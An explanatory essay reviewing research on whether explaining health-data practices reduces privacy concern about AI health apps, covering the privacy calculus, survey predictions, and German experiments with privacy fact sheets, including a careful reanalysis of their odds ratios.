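# Does explaining how health data is used reduce privacy concern about AI health applications?

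## What is explained, and what counts as less concern

AI health applications use machine learning to process information about a person's body or mind. Some draft a doctor's notes from audio of a visit, some score a night's sleep, and some answer questions about symptoms or low mood. All of them need health data, which most people regard as sensitive. In many countries, data protection law requires organisations that collect this data to tell people how they use it. Designers and regulators often expect that this explanation will also make people worry less. In 2022, researchers working on a stress app asked whether it does.

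Whether explaining data use reduces concern depends on what people are told and which reaction researchers measure. "Transparency" often refers to very different messages, and "concern" covers several reactions, so one can rise while another falls.

### Data practices, models and assurances

A data-practice explanation is a statement of what data an organisation collects, why, where and for how long it keeps the data, and who can see it. For example, a company whose migraine app uses an AI model to forecast attacks might write on the welcome screen: "We use your headache diary and sleep times to forecast attacks, keep them on a server in Dublin for two years, and let only you and our support staff see them."

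The company might instead write, "Your risk is high tomorrow mainly because you slept badly two nights running." This is a model explanation, a statement of how an AI system turns data into a particular output. A user who reads it learns why the warning appeared, but not whether an insurer can buy the diary.

Or the company might write, "Your data is safe with us." This is an assurance, with no facts about collection, storage or access that a user could check.

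UK law has separate disclosure requirements for data practices and model logic. Article 13 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), whose UK version is called the UK GDPR, requires an organisation to state its purposes, the recipients of the data and the storage period. A separate item requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that call for legal safeguards. A migraine forecast that the user is free to ignore would probably not count as such a decision.

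The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws a similar line in its guidance on AI. In the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, a "rationale explanation" gives the reasons for a decision, which makes it a model explanation. A "data explanation" covers the data behind a particular decision and the data that trained the model, but not how long a company keeps a user's records. The ICO lists reassurance among the purposes of a data explanation, but this reassurance is about how carefully an organisation prepared its training data.

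Real privacy notices often mix facts with friendly reassurance. A privacy notice is any text that tells users about data practices, from a full legal policy to a short label. Brough, Norton and colleagues (2022), in *The Bulletproof Glass Effect*, studied what happens when a company adds "benevolence cues" to a notice. An interview that Beck and Sanwal (2023) published under the same title gives the example "We care about protecting your privacy!" In one of the notices from the experiments, such a cue took up six of the 22 words. Brough told the TV station WPTV, in *Push for tighter cybersecurity has side effects for workers, shoppers*, that these phrases "offer no legal protection to consumers" but help to build trust. A study that tests only the mixed text cannot show whether the facts or the friendliness affected readers.

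### What studies measure

General privacy concern is a person's worry about how others may collect, use or disclose their data. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. In *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions*, for example, Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate their agreement, on a seven-point scale, with statements about matters such as their discomfort when online companies request personal information.

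*Blissfully Ignorant* (Kehr, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2015) treats this general worry as a disposition that a person brings to every situation. Perceived risk is how likely and how harmful the person thinks misuse of their data would be in one particular situation. The paper's example is an insurer's phone app that records driving. Someone who seldom thinks about privacy may still be reluctant to send an insurer their speed and location, and a habitual worrier may find a particular app harmless.

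Perceived control is how much a person feels they can decide what happens to their data, whether or not they actually can. A "delete my diary" button increases perceived control even if backup copies remain. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) cites earlier work in which control over publication made people less concerned and more willing to share sensitive information. That makes control attractive to designers, but *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) argues that the control on offer is often illusory, so a high score for perceived control is weak evidence of actual protection.

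Stated willingness to share is what people say they would share. Rosenberger and colleagues measured it by averaging the answers to fourteen questions about types of data ranging from demographics to sexual activity, each answered on a scale from "Strongly Unwilling" to "Strongly Willing". Observed behaviour is what people do with their own data, such as whether they sign a consent form or upload a record. Evidence of this kind is scarcer. Herriger, Merlo and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Contingent Privacy Concerns and Exploration of the Privacy Paradox*, reviewed 179 studies and found that researchers had largely neglected actual behaviour.

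One of these measures can change without the others changing. A user of the migraine app might read about the server in Dublin and conclude that misuse is unlikely in this case, but think no better of technology companies in general. He might also be no more willing to share his data, because he has two migraines a year and little use for a forecast. Another user may worry as much as before but fill in the diary because her neurologist has asked for it. Trust can also change separately from privacy concern. Seymour and Such (2022), in *Ignorance is Bliss?*, found that explanations about privacy eased privacy concerns about voice assistants, while explanations about trust made trust concerns worse.

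### The privacy paradox

The best-known mismatch, between what people say about privacy and what they do, is called the "privacy paradox". The term goes back to 2001, according to *The Epidemiology of Patients' Email Addresses in a French University Hospital*, and a 2007 article by Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne popularized it. Solove recounts a German experiment in which 95% of participants said they were interested in protecting their personal information, but nearly all then bought a DVD from the shop that charged one euro less and asked for their date of birth and monthly income.

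Some commentators infer from people's conduct that they value privacy little and that regulators should hold back. Others say biases and manipulative design push conduct away from what people really want. Solove thinks there is no contradiction to explain, because an attitude is a general view of what privacy is worth, whereas giving a birth date to a particular shop is a decision about risk in one context. *Rethinking Privacy Decisions* (Kehr, Wentzel and colleagues, 2015) reports a compatible result: the risks and benefits in a particular situation can partly or fully override people's existing attitudes.

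Cofone also denies the paradox but attributes people's behavior to a different cause, uncertainty. People do not know what companies will do with their data or what harm will follow, so they cannot act on a value they sincerely hold. The rival explanation is that an immediate reward tempts them. Cofone separated the two by testing whether people preferred commitment or flexibility. Someone who fears temptation should want to bind themselves in advance, while someone who is unsure of the risk should want to be able to revise the decision later. People preferred flexibility, which supports the uncertainty explanation.

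If Cofone is right, a clear account of data practices gives people the information they lack. Solove doubts that any account could, because thousands of organisations combine and analyse personal data over many years and nobody can learn enough to judge the result. Cofone's view looks easier to support for an app with one purpose and one recipient than for a national database with many later users.

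People can also disclose less than they said they would, as in an experiment with internet-connected devices that Herriger and colleagues describe. Researchers have studied the privacy paradox mainly in online shopping and social media, as *Measuring the willingness to share personal health information* points out, so its size and even its direction are less certain for health data.

### The privacy calculus and its two predictions

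The most common theory of how people decide whether to share data is the privacy calculus: they share it when the benefits they expect outweigh the risks they perceive. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) traces the idea to Laufer and Wolfe, who wrote of a "calculus of behavior", and to Culnan and Armstrong, who later described it as a rational weighing.

One can write the rule as B > p × h, where B is the expected benefit, p the chance of misuse as the person sees it, and h the harm that misuse would do. Take a migraine sufferer who values the forecasts at 10 on some private scale. She rates the harm of her employer seeing the diary at 100 and guesses the chance of that at one in five. Her perceived risk is 20, and she declines. (Studies seldom collect figures like these. They ask people how far they agree with statements about risk and benefit, and look for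 the same pattern in the scores.)

Now she reads the data-practice explanation. She had imagined that data brokers bought such diaries, but she learns that only she and the support staff can open hers. Her guess falls to one in twenty, her perceived risk falls to 5, and she signs up. *Data Owner Benefit-Driven Design of People Analytics* (2023), which concerns software that analyses employees' data, predicts that greater transparency about data use lowers perceived risk and so favours sharing. An explanation may also raise B. Rosenberger and colleagues suggest that people may share more readily when they can see how a particular type of data improves the service.

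The same rule allows the opposite result. She may not have thought about her employer until the welcome screen mentioned who can see the diary. A notice can raise privacy salience, the degree to which privacy is on a person's mind when they decide. Or the text may contain a fact she dislikes, such as that support staff can read her entries. In either case p goes up, and a person who would have signed up without the explanation now refuses. Rosenberger and colleagues set out both the prediction about salience and the optimistic one.

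Rewriting a notice may help if it worries people by making privacy salient, but only a change in the data practice removes a fact they object to. To tell these two causes apart, researchers can show people a notice that contains nothing objectionable. If worry still rises, objectionable facts are not the cause. In experiments on purchases, Brough and colleagues found that formal notices reduced interest in buying even when they mentioned no worrying practice, though not among people who already had a reason for distrust. The article's title compares such notices to bulletproof glass, which protects the people inside a house but makes a visitor wonder whether the neighbourhood is safe.

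Context can also reverse the prediction. Herriger and colleagues report that among users of connected devices, awareness of data collection was associated with a greater intention to disclose, the opposite of the pattern in online shopping. One proposed reason is that these devices do very little without the user's data. Similarly, a migraine app can do very little if the user leaves the diary empty.

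A message about privacy may also have no effect. In *Are You Willing to Self-Disclose for Science?*, neither a prompt to think about privacy nor a prompt to trust changed what university students disclosed. An unchanged average can mean that nobody reacted, or that the message calmed some people and alarmed others.

The calculus assumes more deliberation than most people give to an app. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026) notes that people have limited attention and usually do not read privacy policies. Kehr and colleagues found that people underestimated the risks of disclosure when the app's screen put them in a good mood. A designer can therefore lower perceived risk with an attractive picture, without conveying any facts about data.

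### Comparisons and odds ratios

To find out which prediction holds, researchers need to compare people who read the explanation with people who read something else. Rosenberger and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned participants to read one of three descriptions of an invented sleep app. Random assignment should make the groups alike apart from the text they read, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the text is the likely cause.

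Other researchers measure the same people's concern before and after they read an explanation, which shows whose concern changed and in which direction. But answers can also change for reasons other than the explanation. The first questionnaire makes people think about privacy, participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, and a data breach may make the news between the two questionnaires. Researchers can separate these influences from the effect of the explanation only if a second group answers both questionnaires without reading it.

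Results on yes-or-no choices often take the form of an odds ratio. Odds compare the people who do something with the people who do not. As *What's the Risk* puts it with a coin, the chance of heads is 50% but the odds are 1:1. Suppose that 60 of 100 people agree to share their migraine diary after an ordinary consent screen, and 75 of another 100 agree after an explanation:

| | Agree | Refuse | Odds of agreeing |
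|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen | 60 | 40 | 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 |
| Explanation | 75 | 25 | 75 ÷ 25 = 3 |

The odds ratio is 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2. The people who read the explanation were 75 ÷ 60 = 1.25 times as likely to agree, not twice as likely, and their rate of agreement was 15 percentage points higher. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and one below 1 would mean the explanation lowered the odds.

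Published figures show the same gap. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* describes a trial in which 73.8% of people with a subsidy took a malaria test, against 51% without one. People with the subsidy were 1.45 times as likely to take the test, but the odds ratio was 2.7. As *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* warns, an odds ratio always makes an effect look larger than the ratio of likelihoods does. The distortion is small when the outcome is rare. A rise from 2% to just under 4% also gives an odds ratio of 2, and in that case "about twice as likely" is a fair description. Readers need the percentages behind an odds ratio to judge how large the distortion is.

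### Lower concern and accurate concern

An explanation can aim to lower concern or to make it accurate, so that people worry about what could really happen to their data, and roughly in proportion to the risk. Correcting a user who wrongly believes that a migraine app company sells her diary does both. But if another user assumes that only his doctor sees his diary, when an advertising partner also receives it, a truthful explanation should make him worry more. That would count as a failure in a study that measured only average worry. If the sample included both users, the average might not change, even though both now judge the app more accurately. Telling them "Your data is safe with us" might calm both, but it would make the second user's beliefs less accurate.

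To test whether people's beliefs are accurate, researchers have to compare them with what happens to the data. *Models Matter* (2024) made this comparison for explanations of differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to data to hide individuals. It scored comprehension and trust separately, and the version of the technique that people understood better was not the one they trusted more.

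Companies benefit when users agree to share data, whether or not those users understand what they have agreed to. *SCOPE* (2026), on the short reasons that phone apps give when they request access to data, cites research in which users were 12% more likely to grant permission if they received a reason. It also cites evidence that some tracking prompts on iPhones used vague or misleading wording. Developers write these texts, and the phone's operating system does not prevent them from breaking the rules. A higher rate of agreement therefore does not by itself show whether users were better informed or only more effectively persuaded.

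## What people say they want to be told

One way to decide what an explanation should contain is to ask prospective readers which facts they want. Many also predict that the facts would reassure them, but this prediction is weaker evidence because they have not seen the facts yet.

### The stress app

In *What Do End-Users Really Want?*, Weitz, Zellner and André (2022) showed 92 people in the United States two designs for a stress-detection app that existed only as a mock-up. One detected stress from heart rate, blood oxygen, skin conductance, calendar entries and hours of sleep. The other used a photo of the user's face. Most participants (88%) chose the sensor design.

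In their own words, 26 participants gave privacy as a reason. One disliked the photo app because "I may not have control over how that photograph may be used". But 38 wrote about how dependable the apps seemed, including one who likened the photo app to pseudoscience, so the 88% is a poor measure of privacy concern.

People who worried about privacy also tended to assume that sensor readings were less personal than a face, a belief nobody checked. A person's calendar and sleep record can reveal a lot, so describing the sensor app truthfully might have made some of these people more worried about the app they had chosen.

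In their discussion, Weitz and colleagues called for research into "whether privacy concerns about a healthcare application persist even if they can be explained". They didn't specify what would be explained, but they may have meant explanations of the model, since the preceding sentence is about using explainable AI to create privacy awareness. Their survey included only model explanations. Participants rated three interactive ways of finding out why the app had classified someone as stressed, none of which covered data storage or access.

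### Which data, and who receives it

In *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth*, Ryan, Hogg and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 users of health apps such as Apple Health, Headspace, Calm and Flo. Several did not need to know how an AI model reached its recommendations, provided that these "don't seem ridiculous", as one put it. Some compared the model to human intuition, which people cannot fully explain either.

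Several people wanted to know which personal data the app collected and used. "What information do they need from me to decide?" one asked. Many also wanted to know what would happen to the data later, above all whether the company would sell it. Three people mentioned period-tracking apps, and one of them feared that a government could use the records to prosecute women who had abortions.

People can want to know how their data is used without expecting the answer to reassure them. One interviewee asked whether companies sold the data to hospitals or on the black market. This person would accept a sale to a hospital for research, but said use for "malicious activities" would be "very wrong".

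*Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* (Kuo, O'Hanlon and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight online focus groups with 41 UK adults. Participants asked similar questions: how long researchers would keep the data, whether copies would remain, how anyone would check that identifying details had been removed, and who would be held accountable for a breach.

Of the three scenarios the focus groups discussed, participants were most comfortable with a university cancer project that needed only limited data. They were more ambivalent about a broad research database, and most cautious about a project that involved a child's data, transfers abroad and a company. They knew the main facts in each case, so the arrangements themselves probably bothered them, and a clearer description would not have changed those. The scenarios differed in several ways, so it is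 impossible to say how much each feature mattered. Participants distrusted companies more than universities or the health service, but many would accept commercial involvement if patients benefited and strict safeguards applied.

Neither group of participants represents the general public. Ryan and colleagues recruited through a Stanford psychiatry web page and interviewed people aged 20 to 36 in August and September 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The British participants were older, averaging 57, but the researchers recruited them partly from a register of people willing to hear about research studies. People on such a register may be more open than most to sharing data.

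### Wanting information and reading it

People who say they want information may not read it. The app users admitted to skipping terms and conditions. "I always push ‘agree’ and move on," one said. They said the texts were too long and complex, and asked for bullet points, a plain list of pros and cons, or a video that users could not skip. Many had also come to see data collection as unavoidable.

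In the stress-app survey, by contrast, 30% of participants said they would spend more than five minutes understanding an explanation, and only 6.5% said they would spend less than one minute. But they were taking a paid survey about an imaginary app, with no task waiting for them, while the interviewees were describing what they do with real apps.

How much people want to know also depends on who is offering the product. One interviewee wanted to know which companies had access to the data, what their background was and whether it would end up on the dark web. The same person said that if a therapist recommended an app and it helped, "I don't think I'd question the data that is being collected." A patient in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* took a similar view of a doctor's AI software, saying "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me",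 though another would have preferred to know. For some people, trust in a professional replaces an explanation. That may be reasonable if the professional has checked how the data is used, but a therapist who recommends a sleep app may not have read its privacy policy.

### Whether the EU's documents answer the questions

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk medical AI to give written "instructions for use" to whoever deploys it, such as a hospital, in addition to the privacy information that data protection law requires. Legislators postponed part of the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, according to El Español's *El AI Act entra en una nueva fase* (2026). The law will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

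In *Transparency in healthcare AI*, Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could tell where to look in such a document. They surveyed 812 adults in the European Economic Area (238 managers, 115 health professionals, 229 patients and 230 IT workers). From a review of 105 earlier studies, they compiled 24 questions that someone might have about a medical AI device. Each participant saw two of the questions, rated the relevance of the information from 1 to 5, and chose which of 12 section headings was most likely to contain the answer. Between 63 and 70 people judged each question.

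Of the 24 questions, the one about data protection had the highest average rating, at 4.72. Patients and managers ranked it first, IT workers second and health professionals third. The questions about whether a person oversees the device (4.45) and whether it is secure against intruders (4.43) had the next highest ratings.

The wording may have raised the scores. Each question followed a sentence stating a possible worry, in this case that the device "surely collects my personal data and health information". But other questions had similar introductions and scored lower, so the wording is unlikely to explain the whole lead. Participants rated all 24 questions above the midpoint, even one about advertisements. They could call every piece of information relevant without giving anything up, so the ranking is more informative than the scores.

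Asked where they would look for the answer about data protection, 61% of participants chose the same section. Agreement reached 71% for human oversight and for cybersecurity, but only 18% for whether the device connects to the regional healthcare system. For 16 of the 24 questions, about half the participants or fewer chose the same section.

Participants saw only the headings, so their agreement does not show that the sections contain the answer. None of the 12 headings mentions the protection of a patient's personal data. The closest cover cybersecurity, the data sets used to train and test the system, and the records of its activity. A patient could read all three sections and still not learn what the company does with her medical record. Spagnolli and colleagues recommend placing the mandatory text inside a broader document organised around users' questions, with pointers to information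 kept elsewhere.

Their list of questions left out who receives the data, whether the company sells it and how long anyone keeps it, all of which the app users and the British focus groups raised. A company could answer the question the list did include, "Does this AI device keep it protected?", by saying yes without giving details.

### The Quebec survey

Many people have never heard of the secondary use of medical records, which is use for something other than the patient's own care. In Quebec, researchers can study health records without telling the patients, often but not always after removing identifying details. Cumyn, Ménard and colleagues surveyed 366 adults there by telephone in October and November 2023 (*Operationalizing transparency regarding the use of health data for research*, 2026). Of the 321 who answered the opening question, 54% did not think that anyone used their health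 data for research. Only about 28% knew that researchers could do so without their knowledge.

The interviewers then told everyone how the system works and asked whether being able to get information would give them more trust in this use of their records. 76% said yes. People aged 18 to 44 were more likely to say yes than older people (roughly 84% against 73%, an odds ratio of 2.0). Even more people, 91%, thought it important for Quebecers to have ways of getting this information within five years.

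Respondents also rated their trust in researchers from five kinds of organisation, and said whether a secure website about data use would increase it:

| Researchers from | High or very high trust | Website would increase trust |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 83% | 70% |
| The healthcare system | 83% | 75% |
| Government-related organisations | 77% | 68% |
| Private companies in Quebec | 59% | 67% |
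| Private companies outside Quebec | 42% | 53% |

Cumyn and colleagues combined the ratings into two scores, by which 82.5% of respondents had high trust in public-sector researchers and 40.3% had high trust in private-sector ones. Respondents trusted companies outside Quebec least, yet the smallest share expected a website to increase trust in them. If people distrusted these companies mainly for lack of information, we would expect that share to be the largest. They more likely object to the profit motive, as many in the British focus groups did, and a website would not remove that motive.

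Only 9.4% of the people approached took part, and two thirds of respondents had a college or university degree, compared with 45% of Quebecers. Cumyn and colleagues say the sample is not representative and they meant it to guide later focus groups.

Before asking about trust, the interviewers read every respondent a short explanation of data practices, which was news to most of them. Because everyone heard it first, the survey can't show whether the explanation raised or lowered trust. The interviewers could have measured this by asking a random half of the sample about trust before reading the explanation. The high scores for public researchers show only that many people trusted them after hearing it.

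### Why a prediction is not an effect

The 76% were predicting how they would react. No respondent had seen the information or been told what it would contain. Someone who imagines a list of cancer studies at the local university will probably say yes, but may trust the system less if the real website shows that a foreign drug company has also used the records. The question had no separate answer for people who would trust the system less, so "no" includes both them and people whose trust would not change.

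Participants in other studies also predicted that transparency would increase their trust. One participant in *Notion of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2023), a study of shopping, film and housing recommendations, asked for charts of the browsing history behind each suggestion and added, "I will definitely trust the system." A carer in *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers* expected to trust a GP who took the time to explain what an AI tool was showing. These statements seem sincere, but they describe how people imagine they would react to an explanation.

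Even when people have the information, they are bad at judging how it changed their attitudes. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) examined survey questions of the form "does this make you more or less likely to…". In 2017, pollsters asked 575 Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against US Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said "more likely". Few of these voters can have been won over by the allegations. They were probably saying that they supported Moore anyway.

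Graham and Coppock call it response substitution when people are asked how much their attitude has changed but report the attitude itself. When they let a random group of participants state their level of support first, that group reported much smaller changes. Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their present attitude and then for the attitude they would have had without the information. The results of this method were closer to those of randomised experiments, but Graham and Coppock still treat them as beliefs about an effect.

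The Quebec answers partly fit this pattern. Respondents who already trusted public-sector researchers had 3.9 times the odds of saying that a website would increase their trust in government researchers. Some may simply have meant that they trust these researchers. Another explanation is that people who trust an organisation are more willing to believe its website. On the main question, however, which produced the 76% figure, existing trust made no detectable difference. Graham and Coppock studied mostly political opinions, so their findings are a reason to doubt the Quebec figure but don't show how far off it is.

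Weitz and colleagues had seen cases in their field where giving people the explanations they asked for did not help. In the stress-app survey, 73% of participants preferred more detailed explanations, but the researchers advise taking this result "with a grain of salt". In an earlier project on a dialogue system, people in the pilot study asked for extensive explanations. Participants in the main study soon found them annoying because they repeated information and got in the way of the task. In another project, people wanted a virtual-reality robot to suggest solutions when it explained its mistakes, but such explanations did not improve their impression of the robot. Both projects concerned explanations of a system's behaviour, but a privacy notice that interrupts a task could annoy people too.

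In *Secondary Uses of Health Data*, Bilodeau, Cumyn and colleagues reviewed 124 texts in 2024 and noted that few studies examine how transparency affects the public. They found a strong association between transparency and trust, but also possible negative effects. In their survey paper, Cumyn and colleagues also advise against assuming that transparency will help. Testing whether the 76% were right would require building the website, showing it to a random half of a new sample and asking both halves how much they trust the researchers.

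## Privacy fact sheets for Germany's electronic health record

The Quebec respondents predicted how information about data use would affect them, while Niklas von Kalckreuth, Markus Feufel and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin tested how such information affected people's decisions. In three online experiments with 737 people in total, participants decided whether to add a medical report to a mock-up of Germany's electronic health record. Those who had just read a privacy fact sheet, a one-page summary of data protection and user controls, chose to add the report more often than those who had not.

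This is strong evidence that an explanation can increase sharing, at least in a simulation. The evidence that it reduced concern is much weaker.

The record stores diagnoses, vaccinations, medication plans and other documents so that a patient's doctors can see them. It is not an AI system, but AI health apps often ask for similar access, such as permission to read a lab report. The experiments are informative about the decision to grant that access, but less so about what an AI company might do with the data afterwards. The fact sheets covered security, user control, and where and for how long the data would be stored. They did not have to cover a company training a model on a patient's diagnosis or inferring a second condition from it.

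### The mock-up and the first experiment

Germany introduced its electronic health record in 2021, and by law patients decide what it contains, who can open it and what to delete. *Enhancing Uploads of Health Data in the Electronic Health Record* (von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2024) cites a survey in which three out of four Germans said they would use the record, and an interview study in which every respondent was worried about its security or privacy.

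For their experiments, the researchers built a click dummy, an imitation app with working buttons but no real data, modelled on the app of the German health insurer BARMER. In the first experiment, 117 people saw either no text about data protection, a short text or a long one (von Kalckreuth, Kopka and colleagues, 2024, *Unlocking the Potential of the Electronic Health Record*). The short text increased uploads, and the long text increased them further.

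### The 2026 trial

The largest experiment, reported in *Privacy Fact Sheets for Mitigating Disease-Related Privacy Concerns and Facilitating Equal Access* (2026), took place in April and May 2024. Von Kalckreuth and Feufel recruited adults in Germany through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Survey software randomly assigned each participant one of four invented medical reports, on a broken wrist, rheumatoid arthritis, gonorrhoea or HIV. It also randomly selected who would see the fact sheet.

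Participants spent several minutes trying out the app, then read a story in which they had recently started using it. The report looked authentic because hospitals and a medical association had let the researchers use their letterheads. About half the participants saw the fact sheet as they went to upload the report. Everyone then answered yes or no. The researchers analysed responses from 393 of the 471 participants. Most of the others had not finished the questionnaire.

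The four diseases differed in stigma and duration. Von Kalckreuth and Feufel expected people to see more risk in uploading information about a stigmatised disease, because a leak could harm a person's job or social life, and more benefit in uploading information about a chronic one. Participants did rate gonorrhoea and HIV as riskier to upload than the other two diseases (5.15 against 3.88 on a seven-point scale), but they saw almost the same benefit for chronic and acute diseases (5.72 against 5.63). The trial therefore tested the effect of varying perceived risk, but provides little evidence about the effect of varying perceived benefit.

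More people uploaded the report if they had seen the fact sheet:

| | Uploaded | Declined | Share uploading | Odds of uploading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With fact sheet | 174 | 21 | 89% | 174 ÷ 21 = 8.3 |
| Without fact sheet | 154 | 44 | 78% | 154 ÷ 44 = 3.5 |

The upload rate was 89.2% among people who saw the sheet and 77.8% among those who didn't. This difference of about 11 percentage points amounts to one additional upload for every nine people who saw the sheet. They were 1.15 times as likely to upload, and their odds of uploading were about 2.4 times as high (8.3 versus 3.5).

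### Why the published odds ratio is 4.5

Von Kalckreuth and Feufel report an odds ratio of 4.5, almost twice the figure from the table. They also write that participants with the sheet were "more than 4 times as likely" to upload, which mistakes an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities. Since 78% of participants without the sheet uploaded, the probability could not have been four times as high with it.

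The odds ratio of 4.5 is not a mistake, but it applies to only one category of disease, apparently the stigmatised ones, rather than to all 393 people. It comes from a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of a yes. The model includes interaction terms, which allow the sheet's effect to differ by disease, so the odds ratio printed beside "fact sheet" is for the baseline category alone. The sheet's odds ratio was 5.95 times as large for stigmatised diseases as for the others. Dividing 4.5 by 5.95 gives about 0.76, the odds ratio for a broken wrist or arthritis.

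The article does not state how many people uploaded in each combination of disease type and sheet. It does give the size of every group and the totals, and one set of whole numbers fits these and comes close to the model's odds ratios. The counts below are this reconstruction, not published data:

| Report | Without fact sheet | With fact sheet | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonorrhoea or HIV | 64 of 101 (63%) | 97 of 110 (88%) | 4.3 |
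| Broken wrist or arthritis | 90 of 97 (93%) | 77 of 85 (91%) | 0.75 |

The two odds ratios differ by a factor of 5.8, close to the published 5.95. With the totals unchanged, the factor would be 8.8 if 63 people in the first cell had uploaded instead of 64, and 3.8 if 65 had. Small differences from the published figures are expected because the model also adjusts for whether the disease was chronic.

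The sheet raised uploads of reports on the stigmatised diseases, gonorrhoea and HIV, by roughly 25 percentage points, making people about 1.4 times as likely to upload them. That is a large effect for one page of text, and it brought uploads nearly up to the level for a broken wrist or arthritis. The sheet made no detectable difference for those two conditions, and the slight fall in the table is well within what chance would produce.

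The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.9 to 11.5. If 63% of people without the sheet upload a stigmatised report, an odds ratio of 1.9 would mean that about 77% of people with the sheet do so, an increase that would still matter to a health service. An odds ratio of 11.5 would mean about 95%.

The privacy calculus can explain why the sheet made a difference only for some diseases. The same drop in the estimated chance of a leak reduces perceived risk more when the leak would do more harm. Suppose people value having a report in the record at 15, and the sheet lowers their estimate of the chance of a leak from one in five to one in ten. For someone who rates the harm of leaking a wrist report at 10, the perceived risk falls from 2 to 1. Both are below 15, so she uploads the report with or without the sheet. For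 someone who rates the harm of leaking an HIV report at 100, the perceived risk falls from 20 to 10, so she uploads the report only if she has read the sheet.

### "You can protect" and "the app protects"

The trial used the wording that had worked best in the 2024 framing experiment. In September 2023, von Kalckreuth and Feufel had asked 227 people to imagine that they had moderate to severe depression and to decide whether to upload the report. One group saw no fact sheet. The others saw one of four versions, which differed in length and framing (how the text presented the same information).

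The app-centred and patient-centred versions described the same app and data practices. In the app-centred versions, participants read "The eCare app protects your medical findings from unauthorized access". In the patient-centred versions, they read "You can protect your medical findings from unauthorized access with the eCare app".

The patient-centred wording led to more uploads than the app-centred wording (odds ratio 4.0, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.3). It also made people feel more in control of their data, with average ratings of 6.5 against 4.7 on a seven-point scale.

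Some of this might be learning, since the mock app let users grant and withdraw permission to view a report, and it is useful to know that you can hide a depression diagnosis from your dentist. But the phrase "you can protect" can also give readers credit for protection that the software provides whatever they do. The experiment did not test whether people who read the patient-centred text understood the controls better, so it cannot show whether they made a better-informed decision or responded to more flattering wording.

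The control ratings also have a weakness. Participants gave them after deciding about the upload and soon after reading a text that told half of them what they could do, so some may have just repeated the text. The group without a fact sheet did not answer this question. The experiment therefore shows that one wording produced a stronger feeling of control than another, but it did not test whether people feel more in control with a fact sheet than without one. The researchers also did not report whether the people who felt most in control were the ones who uploaded.

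Other researchers have changed people's choices by changing only the wording. Von Kalckreuth and Feufel cite experiments on social networks in which people disclosed more when a menu was called "Privacy Settings" instead of "App Settings", or when an option read "tag me" instead of "do not tag me". People were also more likely to accept cookies when told that most users do.

Von Kalckreuth and Feufel cite *Misplaced Confidences: Privacy and the Control Paradox* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2013) as evidence that people who feel more in control may become more willing to disclose sensitive information. They present this as a reason to emphasise control, but it is also a reason for caution, because the feeling of control may extend to risks that the controls do not affect. For example, a patient can decide which doctors can open her HIV report, but that setting does not protect her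 against a security flaw in the system that stores it.

### Long or short

The framing experiment did not confirm that longer texts work better. The odds ratio for the long version compared with the short one was 2.4, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 6.1. Von Kalckreuth and Feufel conclude that framing matters and length does not, but the confidence interval includes a substantial advantage for the long text. The estimate is in the same direction as the first experiment's result, and the sample was probably too small to settle whether length matters. Readers also found the long version slower to read, which could matter more to a patient in a crowded waiting room than to a paid survey participant.

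The researchers excluded 45 of the original 295 participants for failing attention checks about the content of the fact sheet. Only people who had seen a sheet could fail, so the exclusions removed nearly a fifth of those assigned one and nobody from the comparison group. The result therefore describes what happens when people read a fact sheet carefully. If a hospital put the sheet in its app, it would also reach people who tap "continue" without reading, and the average effect would probably be smaller.

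This problem hardly affects the 2026 trial, in which only four people failed the attention check.

### Whether concern fell

The trial's title refers to "mitigating" privacy concerns, but its main outcome was uploads. Testing whether concern fell would require comparing how risky the upload seemed to participants with and without the fact sheet. Von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2026) had the data for this comparison because they asked every participant about risk after the decision, but they report the risk ratings only by disease. The list of appendices includes no table of risk ratings by fact sheet.

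The researchers infer the fall in concern from the rise in uploads. They say a "plausible explanation" is that the sheet made people feel more in control, which lowered the perceived risk and made uploading easier. This fits the finding that the rise was in uploads about diseases that people considered risky, but other explanations fit it too.

People might have worried just as much about a leak but uploaded the report anyway, because they had learned that they could delete it or restrict access later. Cofone's finding that people value flexibility when they are unsure of a risk makes this plausible. This control may be worth less than it seems, because a doctor who has read a report may remember it after the patient deletes it.

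Participants may also have taken the sheet as a hint about what the researchers wanted, because they read reasons to feel safe immediately before a yes-or-no question about uploading. The comparison group in the experiments saw no page. A control group that read an equally long and friendly page about something else, such as the medical benefits of the record, would help separate the effect of the explanation's content from the effect of the hint.

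Publishing the risk ratings for the two groups would help but would not fully settle the matter, because participants gave the ratings after they had decided. People sometimes adjust their opinions to fit a choice they have just made, so someone who has uploaded an HIV report may call the upload safe partly for that reason. Asking some participants about risk before they decide would avoid this problem, although the question might make them think harder about privacy.

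### Imagined illness

The trial did not put participants' privacy at risk, because the diagnoses were fictitious and no one's data was sent anywhere. Von Kalckreuth and Feufel acknowledge that the uploads were a proxy for real behaviour, and recommend studies with "real data, real accounts, and real consequences".

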